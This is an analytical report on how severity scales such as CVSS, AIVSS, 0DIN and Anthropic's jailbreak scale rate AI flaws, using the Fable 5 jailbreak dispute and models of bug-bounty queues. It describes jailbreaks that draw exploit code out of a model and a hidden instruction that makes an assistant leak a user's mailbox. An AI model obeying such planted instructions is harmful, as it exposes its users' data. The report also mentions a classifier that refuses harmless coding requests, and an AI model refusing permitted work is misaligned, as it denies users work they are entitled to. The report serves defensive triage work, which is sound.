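FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* sorts the measurements behind the score into four groups. The Base group covers features of a vulnerability that stay the same over time and wherever the software runs. The other three cover current threats, the user's own environment and supplementary information. People usually quote the Base score, which combines how easy the attack is with how much damage it does.

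Version 3.1 is the easiest to work through by hand. The scorer rates the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as none, low or high, which count as 0, 0.22 and 0.56. If the damage stays within the system that has the flaw, the formula is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

A second formula produces an exploitability score from four facts: whether the attacker can work remotely, needs special conditions, needs an account, and needs the victim to do something. The Base score is the sum of the impact and exploitability scores, rounded up to the next tenth and capped at 10. If the impact score is zero, the Base score is also zero, however easy the attack is.

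In Ben's case the stranger could have asked for any message in the mailbox, so the loss of confidentiality is high. The assistant sent one email Ben hadn't approved, which is a low loss of integrity, and the service kept running. The impact is therefore 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.78), or 4.217. The stranger attacked remotely, under ordinary conditions and without an account. If the scorer decides Ben didn't have to do anything, exploitability is 3.887. The total of 8.104 rounds up to 8.2, which is in the High band.

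Two judgement calls could change that number. If the scorer treats Ben's request for a summary as an action the attack depended on, the score falls to 7.1. If the scorer instead treats the assistant and the mailbox as separate systems, with a flaw in one damaging the other, a different version of the formula applies and the score rises to 9.3, which is Critical. Such disagreements are familiar enough that a short guide for website owners, Digital Matters' *How to Read a CVSS Score* (2026), explains why they happen.

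Ana's report involves none of the three losses, so its impact and score are both zero. A generous scorer could argue that she made the assistant do something its developer had forbidden and count that as a low loss of integrity, which would raise the score to 4.3, or Medium. But the score would also be 4.3 if the recipe were for a pathogen that could kill thousands of people, because the scorer has nowhere to record the text's content. Version 4.0 lets scorers note a risk of physical injury, but this is meant for systems whose failure can hurt someone, such as medical devices.

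CVSS helps people who run software work out what an attacker could do to it. Its poor fit for jailbreaks isn't a mistake, because a jailbreak mostly endangers people who have never used the product.

### Scores designed for AI

OWASP has been developing a version of CVSS for AI systems, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), and released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* explains that the system starts from CVSS 4.0 and adds factors that make a flaw more serious in an agent, such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use. Like CVSS, it produces a score from 0 to 10. OWASP intends the score to help an organisation decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it.

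According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, AIVSS covers jailbreaks, model manipulation, poisoned training data and agents that depart from their instructions. It suits Ben's report well because a scorer can now take into account that his assistant can read a whole mailbox and send messages without asking. Cleo's report might also rate higher than under CVSS, because her assistant could send 200 fraudulent emails by itself. But an agent's independence and tools don't affect how dangerous a recipe is. A chatbot that can only write text would score low on both factors even if it explained how to make a nerve agent.

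0DIN, a bounty programme that accepts reports about many companies' models, has the opposite problem because its *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores only jailbreaks, from 0 to 10, and so can't rank Ben's report. The share of developers affected counts for 25% of the score and the share of models affected for 15%. The jailbreak's flexibility across subjects and the danger of its outputs count for 30% each.

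Adding the parts together can rank a mild jailbreak above a far more dangerous one. Suppose Ana's story works on every model tested and on most subjects, but the answers are mild. With 0.8 for flexibility and 0.2 for danger, it scores 7.0. Suppose a second jailbreak works on one developer in five, one model in ten and hardly any subject except biology, but produces complete instructions for a weapon. With 0.1 for flexibility and 1.0 for danger, it scores just under 4. That ranking may suit a bounty programme that wants to know which tricks work most widely, but a company should not use it to decide what to fix tonight.

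### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute about the severity of one jailbreak led the US government to restrict a commercial AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, which was better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters for dangerous requests that Anthropic calls classifiers. A serious bypass of these filters might have given the public capabilities that Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

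Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it imposed export controls on both models. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

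*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. The government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model. Officials said the report of the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to Resilient Cyber, they were concerned that a leading model that people could jailbreak into helping with cyberattacks would be a national security risk in the wrong hands. Anthropic called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the government had given it only "verbal evidence".

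Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the report with the government and Amazon, and tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models that Anthropic lists, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked as a precaution.

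Willison (2026) quoted a similar argument that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and that nobody could remove the capability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Defenders have to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and the test may look much like an attack.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, but it named the models it tested, so the government could repeat the comparison. A better reason for caution is that the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Officials who heard about the bypass on 12 June didn't yet have Anthropic's test results and had to worry about what else the same prompts might unlock. After the tests, Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

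On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that could find the same vulnerabilities.

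Amazon's bypass didn't expose anyone's data, so under the usual reading of CVSS it would score zero, yet it took a widely used product offline for almost three weeks. A company that files jailbreaks under product feedback could easily miss one that its government regards as an emergency. The episode is also a reason not to treat every jailbreak of a powerful model as a crisis. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation, Britain's AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Officials already had reason to expect that experts could get past some of the safeguards, but they lacked an agreed way to judge how much a particular bypass mattered.

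### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it was drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published the details at the start of July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft.

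Staff score a jailbreak on four axes. Two measure what it gives an attacker, and two measure how soon it could become a real-world problem.

| Axis | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work, or greatly speeds up an expert |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
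| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or almost anyone could find it |

Staff score capability gain first. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing they didn't already have, staff stop scoring and rate it CJS-0. Otherwise they add up the four scores and convert the total into a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough on its own to need a response, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other known problems.

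The first of these reasons lets staff correct a weakness that the scale shares with 0DIN's. A jailbreak that worked only once, after weeks of effort, would earn few points for breadth or ease, even if it revealed an unknown flaw in software that half the world's companies use. Staff could still raise it to the top level.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of the scale. Anthropic gives the highest rating, CJS-4, to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, and the lowest, CJS-0, to a prompt that produces a harmless SQL injection of the sort found in common tutorials.

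Anthropic's most useful example involves Log4Shell, a flaw in log4j, a very widely used tool for recording events in Java programs. *Log4shell*, a paper on the flaw, explains that people discovered in December 2021 that sending log4j specially written text could make it contact an outside server and run whatever code that server supplied. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find this flaw at different times.

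Anthropic assumes that in December 2021 no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell. The attacker would have gained a way into a vast number of computers before anyone knew they needed protecting, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same prompt and answer give the attacker nothing new, and the rating falls to CJS-0.

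Log4Shell, by contrast, received the maximum CVSS score, as CodeAnt AI notes, and its Base score doesn't fall as the flaw becomes better known. That makes sense because a computer that still runs the old software is as easy to break into as it was in 2021. CVSS rates the flaw in the software, while the other score rates how much a model adds to an attacker's ability to find it.

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that jailbreak would probably also rate CJS-0. The government restricted a model for the first time over something that would rate at the bottom of both scales. Anthropic drafted the new scale just after the dispute and made its own best argument the first step, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of it. But the principle is sound. If an attacker can get the same help from a model anyone can download, blocking it in Fable 5 protects very few people.

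The principle has less force when the alternatives are other companies' hosted models. If the same jailbreak works on four companies' models, each company could say that its own model adds nothing to what the other three offer, and nobody would have to fix anything. Scorers could avoid this by comparing a jailbroken model only with tools that nobody can withdraw, which would exclude any competitor's model that could later block the request.

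A jailbreak scores lower on the discoverability axis if the researcher keeps it secret, and gets the maximum score if the researcher posts it online. That is reasonable for deciding how quickly to respond, since a public jailbreak is more urgent. But it would be a bad basis for payment, because researchers would earn less for acting responsibly.

### Who keeps the score

Resilient Cyber raises two further objections to Anthropic's scale. The first is that it ignores where the model is running. The same jailbreak matters much more if the model controls a company's live servers than if it answers questions for a shop's customers. This objection is fair from the shop's point of view, but it matters less to a developer worried about a criminal who wants help writing an attack, because the criminal can choose whichever version of the model is most useful.

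The other objection is that Anthropic and its partners would be grading their own products. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body such as OWASP to own the scale, though its author is a founding member of the AIVSS project and so isn't neutral either. Outside testers' experience supports the objection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, but "contest severity" even with it and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. The rule against lowering a CJS level would prevent some of this, but a company that wanted a low rating could still choose low scores on the four axes.

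CNAS proposes that the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency receive reports of serious jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on other companies' models. The comparison with other models would then come before the government acts, rather than after, as it did in June. Officials could match their response to the results, from asking for a fix to cutting off public access.

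CNAS also suggests four measures of its own. Universality and diffusion closely resemble Anthropic's breadth and discoverability, and "unlocks" measures how dangerous the output is compared with what people can already get. The fourth, depth, measures whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an extended task that an agent carries out alone. All four apply to any subject, including biology, whereas Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks.

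The narrow scope of Anthropic's scale leaves large gaps even if a company uses it alongside CVSS.

| Report | CVSS 3.1 Base score | CJS level |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's napalm recipe | 0 | None, as it isn't about cyberattacks |
| Ben's leaked sales figures | 7.1 to 9.3 | None, as it isn't a jailbreak |
| Cleo's fake bank messages | Probably 0 | Probably none, as Anthropic treats fraud separately |
| A jailbreak for biological weapons | 0 | None |
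| A public prompt that unlocks many kinds of cyberattack | 0 | CJS-4 |

The fourth row is the most worrying. The jailbreaks for which Anthropic and OpenAI pay the most have no level on either scale.

### Comparing a top-level jailbreak with a Critical data theft

Suppose a company receives two reports. One describes a CJS-4 jailbreak that anyone can copy from a public forum. The other describes a hidden instruction that lets a stranger empty any user's mailbox, and it has a CVSS score of 9.3. Comparing the two ratings can't show which problem is worse, because they measure different things. The CJS level estimates how much danger the jailbreak adds to the world, mostly for people who aren't the company's users. The CVSS score estimates what an attacker can take from the company's own users.

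One severity scale could cover both policy violations and security exploits, since CVSS already compares unlike things. It gives a total loss of confidentiality the same weight as a total loss of availability, although a hospital might much prefer a leak to a week without its computers, and a newspaper protecting its sources might prefer the outage. Security teams accepted these weights because a rough common order was better than none, and since a committee chose them, another committee could choose weights for jailbreaks.

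The most ambitious way to rank both kinds of report is on a single scale of expected harm, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by how bad it would be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone exploits the mailbox flaw before the company fixes it, and that this would cost 100,000 users $50 each. The expected loss is $1 million. Suppose also that there is a one in 100,000 chance that someone uses the jailbreak to cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people, for an expected loss of 0.1 lives. If the company values a life at $10 million, that is also $1 million, so the two reports rank equally.

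The tie depends almost entirely on the "one chance in 100,000", which nobody knows how to measure. The jailbreak would be ten times worse than the data theft if the true figure were one in 10,000, and a tenth as bad if it were one in a million. Records of past data thefts help the company estimate the harm from another one, but it has nothing similar for a disaster that has never happened, so the ranking effectively depends on which probability someone chooses.

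Expected harm is still useful for ranking reports when the gap is wide. Ana's napalm recipe is easy to find elsewhere, so even a high guess about its misuse puts it far below an open mailbox. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would rank far above a flaw that reveals one user's first name. Staff don't need a formula for cases like these, and in closer cases a formula would only hide the fact that the ranking depends on a guess.

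A company could instead rank the two kinds separately. The security team would work through its list by CVSS score and the safety team through its list by CJS level or something similar, each with its own staff. This avoids a false comparison, and it works as long as the teams don't need the same people. But Ben's and Ana's reports may both need the people who train the model. Somebody also has to decide whether to take a product offline, and if both teams go to an executive on the same night, the executive will have to rank their requests with or without a shared scale.

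The third option is to keep two scales with a shared top tier. Any report that meets a common description of an emergency is handled first, whichever team received it, and the teams rank everything else separately. The US government already has a scale for cyber incidents that defines its levels by their consequences. Matthews's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* reports that the scale has six levels, from white to black. Black means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. The definition doesn't mention how the attack works, so a jailbreak and a data theft could both meet it.

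A developer would need to add something about its own users, because the theft of every customer's mail is plainly an emergency even if it doesn't threaten infrastructure or lives. It couldn't simply combine CJS-4 with everything CVSS rates as Critical, either, because the CVSS Base score doesn't count victims. Ben's leak might score 9.3 even if it affected only a few people using an experimental product. The top tier would also have to include jailbreaks for biological weapons, which neither scale covers.

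Below the top tier, the two teams can still compare how fast a problem is likely to get worse. Anthropic's third and fourth axes measure how easily an attacker could use a jailbreak and how easily they could find it. CVSS also measures how easy an attack is and how serious the current threat is. These measures are much more alike than danger to the world and the loss of a user's mail. If the people who train the model have to fix both a jailbreak that is all over social media and a way to steal data that only one trusted researcher knows about, they have good reason to start with the jailbreak, even if nobody can say which would eventually do more damage.

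Security teams have been moving in this direction for ordinary software. Resilient Cyber reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has stopped using CVSS scores to set deadlines for federal agencies and now uses a decision framework called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. Resilient Cyber criticized the old approach because a CVSS score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, whether outsiders can reach the affected system and whether attackers can automate the attack. Staff could answer similar questions about a jailbreak without first agreeing on how to weigh the harm from stolen email against the harm from dangerous instructions.

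A shared top tier is the most practical of the three options because it requires a comparison only where a mistake would do the most harm. It would not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5, in which the two sides disagreed about whether the jailbreak was dangerous at all. To prevent a dispute like that, the company would also need to test a reported jailbreak against weaker models within hours and let an outsider check the result.

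## Whether a shared queue delays urgent reports

A shared top tier works only if somebody recognises an emergency soon after it is reported. Supporters of separate programmes doubt that this would happen in a merged queue, where reports like Ana's may far outnumber reports like Ben's. Ben's report of a leak could wait behind many reports about napalm recipes.

No company appears to publish triage times for the two kinds of report side by side. The nearest figures cover only security reports. When OpenAI's security bounty opened, Fortune (2023) reported that staff confirmed or rejected reports within two hours on average, but the programme had found only 14 vulnerabilities by then. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but staff can acknowledge a report before judging it. The company gives no deadline for acknowledging jailbreak reports, which go to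 a separate address.

Companies also reveal little about how many content reports they receive or what share is valid. According to DIGIT, OpenAI's safety bounty had made only its first two awards when the company's much older security bounty had rewarded 417 reports, but neither figure includes rejected reports. Google paid $890,000 for AI-related problems in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* (2026), but Google's review of the year gives no count of content reports. The documented surges have mostly been in ordinary security reports. In May 2026 *Policy Pulse* urged companies to decide who would triage universal jailbreaks "before the volume hits", which suggests that the worst was still expected.

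### More reports, and better ones

AI tools have made it easier both to find real flaws and to write convincing reports about flaws that don't exist. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) cites figures from a talk about running Microsoft's queue. Microsoft now receives about 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before. About 24% describe nothing that needs fixing, down from a peak of 42%. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem doesn't exist.

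The average report has therefore improved while the burden has grown. At these rates, Microsoft loses at least 2,400 hours a month to reports that lead nowhere, the full-time work of about 15 engineers. When it received 1,000 reports a month, it could have lost at most 1,000 hours at an hour each. Microsoft's portal accepts both kinds of report, so the total may include some like Ana's, but Ellis doesn't give a breakdown.

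Ellis, who helped build Bugcrowd's triage queues, explains that the designers tried never to reject a real vulnerability. A false alarm wastes an hour, but a company that wrongly rejects a report misses the bug and may lose the researcher's goodwill. So a skilled person reviewed every plausible report, which was practical when few plausible reports were wrong.

The best public record of the change comes from curl, a free data transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, ran a bug bounty from 2019 that paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In most years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5% as people sent in what Stenberg calls "AI slop". He stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

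The slop then largely gave way to good reports, which were also hard to manage. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026). The share of confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to about 15%, according to daily.dev's summary of another of Stenberg's posts (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). About 43% more described bugs that didn't affect security (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). The team had to investigate those too, and Stenberg was spending almost all his days on the list.

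HackerOne told Stenberg that reports to comparable projects, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly in the year before he ended the bounty. But by April 2026 the security firm TrendAI was receiving three times as many reports as before, according to CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*. HackerOne has also stopped accepting new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012. It says in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* that it did so because the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them has changed.

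### Limits that ignore what a report says

Some companies have responded by restricting who can report or how often. Apple limited how many reports each researcher could have open at once. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes how this limit blocked a report from Bynario, an Italian startup that had used an OpenAI model to look for flaws in Apple's Mac software. The report covered a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac and might have sold for $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market.

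The limit applied regardless of how serious the flaw was. Google tried to filter by quality instead. In March 2026 it began requiring stronger proof from people reporting to its open-source programme, so that staff could "focus on the most critical threats", according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). The stricter requirement didn't prevent the pause in October.

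curl's latest answer is to sort by urgency. Since 26 October 2026, reporters have had to post vulnerabilities of low or medium severity on a public page, while high and critical ones stay in a private queue on HackerOne. Anyone who is unsure can use the private queue and let the team decide. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), a page of posts on the change, Stenberg writes that the team could quickly place over 90% of past submissions below high severity. He doesn't expect the change to reduce the work on each report, but hopes that outsiders will share it.

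curl had already shown that a swamped team can still act fast on the right report. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The security team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The report included everything the team needed to reproduce the attack, which must have helped.

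Curl's experience suggests that staff can often tell how urgent a report is long before they finish investigating it. But all of curl's reports concern security, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if hundreds of jailbreak reports arrived too.

### Two hundred reports at DEF CON

An exercise at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2024 gives a better idea of what judging content reports is like. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The exercise tested the coordinated flaw disclosure process that Cattell and colleagues had proposed, so participants had to show that the model broke a promise in its documentation. The organisers had made these promises impossible to keep so that participants would have plenty to report.

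Participants filed 200 reports. A panel of staff from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes assessed whether each flaw mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. The panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 prize fund. McGregor and colleagues don't say how many reports it accepted, but it sent most back at the first stage of review. The most common reason was that a report gave one example of a known kind of failure without showing a systematic flaw.

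Jailbreaks nearly overwhelmed the panel. On the first day, it introduced a $50 award for an interesting single prompt, alongside a $500 award for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants realised they could mass-produce jailbreaks and claim $50 for each. By the end of the day, the panel had stopped paying the smaller award for jailbreaks and required anyone who found one to show that it worked more generally.

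This annoyed one security engineer who had been relying on single jailbreaks. But he talked to the panel, learned how to gather better evidence and finished with $2,350, almost a third of the total paid. The panel thought he wouldn't have kept going without the early $50 awards. So small payments can attract people who later do valuable work, but they can also overwhelm the staff who judge the submissions.

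Judging was slow for other reasons too. The panel had to decide whether an answer was harmful, which could depend on the user's purpose or on local law and custom. Judging some reports required knowledge of chemistry or law. The panel also had to give participants a lot of help with their reports, and spot checks found that some reports made claims that didn't match their own data.

Many of the reports also reflected a single setting. OLMo had a separate filter, WildGuard, meant to stop harmful answers. When WildGuard detected a problem, it told OLMo to refuse but didn't force a refusal, so a jailbreak could still succeed. The panel learned this only while reviewing the reports. A company in that position could save a lot of time by grouping the reports and repairing the filter before judging each prompt.

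One of the most useful reports came from a participant with a background in policy research, who noticed that the documentation seemed to approve of using OLMo for legal advice and showed that some of the model's advice was wrong. The panel changed the documentation. The report didn't involve a jailbreak, so a company that treated every content report as one might have missed the problem.

The participants were testing a model's answers and had no mailbox to break into, so the exercise can't show whether jailbreak reports delay exploit reports. It does show that jailbreak reports can overwhelm a small team within a day, and that the team can reduce the number of reports by asking for better evidence.

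### An illustrative queue

A simple calculation can separate the effect of sharing a queue from the effect of the order in which staff handle reports. Suppose, for illustration, that a company can handle an average of 50 reports a day and receives five exploit reports and 40 content reports a day. Five is realistic for a large security programme, since Google's cloud bounty processed 1,774 reports in 2025, or about five a day (SecurityWeek, 2026). The figure of 40 is a guess.

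The calculation uses the standard M/M/1 model, in which reports arrive at random, handling times vary at random, and the team works on one report at a time. If λ is the number of reports that arrive each day and μ is the number the team can handle, the average wait before anyone starts on a report is:

Wait = λ ÷ [μ × (μ − λ)] = 45 ÷ (50 × 5) = 0.18 days

Everyone waits equally long on average, because the team takes reports in order of arrival. Now suppose it always takes exploits first, but finishes any report it has already started. A new exploit has to wait for the report in progress, which takes λ ÷ μ², or 0.018 days on average, and for any exploits ahead of it. Content reports also have to wait for exploits that arrive after them. The waits become:

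Exploit wait = 0.018 ÷ (1 − 5/50) = 0.02 days

Content wait = 0.018 ÷ [(1 − 5/50) × (1 − 45/50)] = 0.20 days

Finally, suppose the company divides the same staff into two fixed teams. The security team can handle eight reports a day and the content team 42. The first formula now applies to each team separately:

Exploit wait = 5 ÷ (8 × 3) = 0.21 days

Content wait = 40 ÷ (42 × 2) = 0.48 days

| Arrangement | Exploit wait | Content wait | In minutes of an eight-hour day |
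|---|---|---|---|
| One queue, in order of arrival | 0.18 days | 0.18 days | 86 and 86 |
| One queue, exploits first | 0.02 days | 0.20 days | 10 and 96 |
| Two fixed teams | 0.21 days | 0.48 days | 100 and 229 |

In the first arrangement, Ben's report waits nine times as long as it would if exploits went first, so critics of merging are right that this arrangement delays urgent reports. The delay comes from the lack of a priority rule, and the company can add one without splitting the queue. The rule makes people like Ana wait about ten minutes longer. Splitting the staff makes everybody wait longer, because the security team is idle more than a third of the time and can't help the content team, which is almost always busy.

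An urgent jailbreak report can also go to the front of the queue. If one of the 40 content reports each day were dangerous enough to get the same priority as exploit reports, the exploit reports would wait about 13 seconds longer on average.

A real team has several people working at once, which would change all these waits. But with the same total capacity, exploits would still wait a ninth as long under the priority rule as they would in order of arrival. In the model, people also judge the last report of the day as accurately as the first. Stenberg writes that false reports take a "serious mental toll", and a tired reader could dismiss Ben's leak after 30 versions of the grandmother story.

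### When separate teams are faster

The two fixed teams might be quicker than a mixed one, since each would see only the kind of report it knows best. If specialisation made both teams 20% faster, exploits would wait 0.11 days and content reports 0.08. Both waits are shorter than in a shared queue handled in order of arrival, but exploits would still wait much longer than if they went first. The security team would have to handle between 18 and 19 reports a day, more than twice its original eight, to match the 0.02-day wait under the priority rule.

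A company could achieve this by moving staff from content to security. But the content team would then handle fewer than 32 reports a day while receiving 40, so its backlog would grow without limit.

This is a problem for the proposal to combine one intake with separate assessment. Two specialist teams would still judge the reports, so the waits would be the same as with separate programmes, plus the time it takes to sort. A company needs staff who can judge both kinds of report to get the full benefit of a single queue. A more realistic compromise is to train some people to help the other team with its simpler reports when their own queue is empty.

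The priority rule also depends on sorting reports quickly. Suppose one extra person reads every report first and takes five minutes on average. This would add about ten minutes to each report, including the wait for the reader, so an exploit would wait 0.04 days instead of 0.02. The company would have to pay for almost four hours of reading a day. If sorting took as long as a full investigation, there would be no point in doing it first.

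Sorting can be fast because the reader only has to understand what a report alleges. An engineer may need an hour to find out whether Ben's assistant leaks mail, but anyone can see in a minute or two that he is reporting a leak. Microsoft's *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (2026) announced more automation to check the quality and severity of vulnerabilities, with people still involved. Similar software could speed up sorting further, at least for security reports.

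If exploits go first, everyone also has a reason to describe their report as an exploit, even if it isn't one. Stenberg complained that "every report is labeled critical", according to LWN. He also asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports.

In a priority queue, false exploit reports would delay real ones more than any number of jailbreak reports would. If content reports doubled to 80 a day, the team couldn't keep up with them, but exploits would still wait only 0.022 days. If instead 40 false exploits arrived each day along with the five real ones, the real ones would wait 0.20 days, and the team would have time for only five of the 40 content reports. Since the recent floods have consisted mainly of security reports, a merged queue may be worse for people reporting serious jailbreaks than for people like Ben.

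Two fixed teams would protect the content reports from this flood, keeping their wait at 0.48 days. But the security team would receive 45 reports a day and handle eight, so Ben's leak could wait for weeks. A company with one queue could get much of the same protection by reserving some staff time for content reports and requiring evidence, such as a working demonstration, before putting a report in the fast group.

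The two arrangements differ most when somebody puts an exploit in the wrong group. In the shared queue, Ben's report would wait about 0.20 days with the content reports, and whoever opened it could deal with it or pass it on. With separate programmes, it would wait 0.48 days for the content team and, if they recognised it as an exploit, another 0.21 days for the security team. If the content team closed it as out of scope, as Anthropic first did with Rehberger's report, it would be lost unless Ben reported it again.

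## What reporters get on each side of the line

A faster queue doesn't help a reporter if the company never promised to answer. Several large developers publish terms that tell people like Ben when they will get a reply and what they may say in public. People like Ana often get only an email address or a feedback button. Critics of separate programmes suspect that companies neglect content reports as a result.

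### What 264 companies accept

The broadest evidence comes from *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). The researchers took 264 companies from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They searched bounty platforms, search engines and company websites for a way to report a vulnerability, and found none for 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies. The researchers counted how often the policies of those 48 accepted or excluded each kind of problem.

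| Problem | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a confidential model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

In their introduction, the researchers put the share for hallucinations at 17%, but one acceptance out of seven is 14%.

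These percentages are based on very few policies. The figure for jailbreaks is three out of 11, so it would rise to 45% if two companies changed their policies. The percentages also leave out roughly 250 companies whose policies don't mention jailbreaks, some of which might accept a serious report anyway. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy doesn't mention AI. The counts are therefore better evidence of which problems companies prefer to hear about than of how many companies would help Ana.

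The order still shows that companies most readily accept problems they define by a loss of security, such as unauthorised access to data. The study covers policies up to August 2025, but Google's AI bounty and OpenAI's safety bounty, which both opened later, follow the same pattern.

Piao and colleagues also recorded companies' reasons for excluding AI problems. Companies most often cited a lack of demonstrable impact (eight cases) or regarded the behaviour as expected (seven). They argued that no patch was possible in only two cases. Google and OpenAI have both defended separate programmes by arguing that content problems are hard to fix, but other companies seem to rely on that argument much less.

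Of the study's 33 bounties with public rewards for AI problems, 20 used the same prices as for ordinary software, nine paid more than for most ordinary problems of similar severity, and four paid less, so the study doesn't show that companies generally pay less for AI problems. Content reporters miss out on rewards mainly because their reports don't qualify. Eight companies directed AI problems to a channel outside their disclosure programme, such as a form or a dedicated email address, and none of them offered a reward there.

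### What the incident records show

Piao and colleagues compared these policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures involving AI. They concluded that most incidents concern content safety, which companies seldom accept as a reportable problem. Their figures show that content is the largest group, but not clearly a majority. Of about 320 incidents linked to the companies whose policies mention AI, 26% involved discrimination or toxic content and 15% involved misinformation, or 41% in total. Elsewhere they put toxic content and false information together at 47%. Content problems make up a majority only if they include some of the incidents classed as general failures and limitations, which account for another 25%.

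The database can't show how common each kind of problem is. It relies heavily on press reports and public submissions, and a fake video of a politician attracts more of both than a leak that a company quietly fixes. If the stranger who took Ben's sales figures had left no trace, nobody would have known to record the incident.

An incident also isn't the same as a fault that someone could have reported. If a person uses an image generator to make a misleading picture that its rules allow, the picture may do harm, but the developer has no broken safeguard to repair. A count of incidents also gives an insulting reply the same weight as a dangerous medical error. The records still show that content harms happen regularly at companies that often decline reports of them, so those companies can't dismiss such reports as hypothetical.

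### Replies, payment and secrecy

Anthropic covers both kinds of report in one document, so its terms for each can be compared directly. It commits to acknowledging Ben's report within three business days, making its best efforts to keep him updated, and naming him in any public disclosure it makes if he agrees. OpenAI also credits people in its security advisories on request. In a short passage of its document, Anthropic invites Ana to send an email but doesn't promise her a reply, credit or money.

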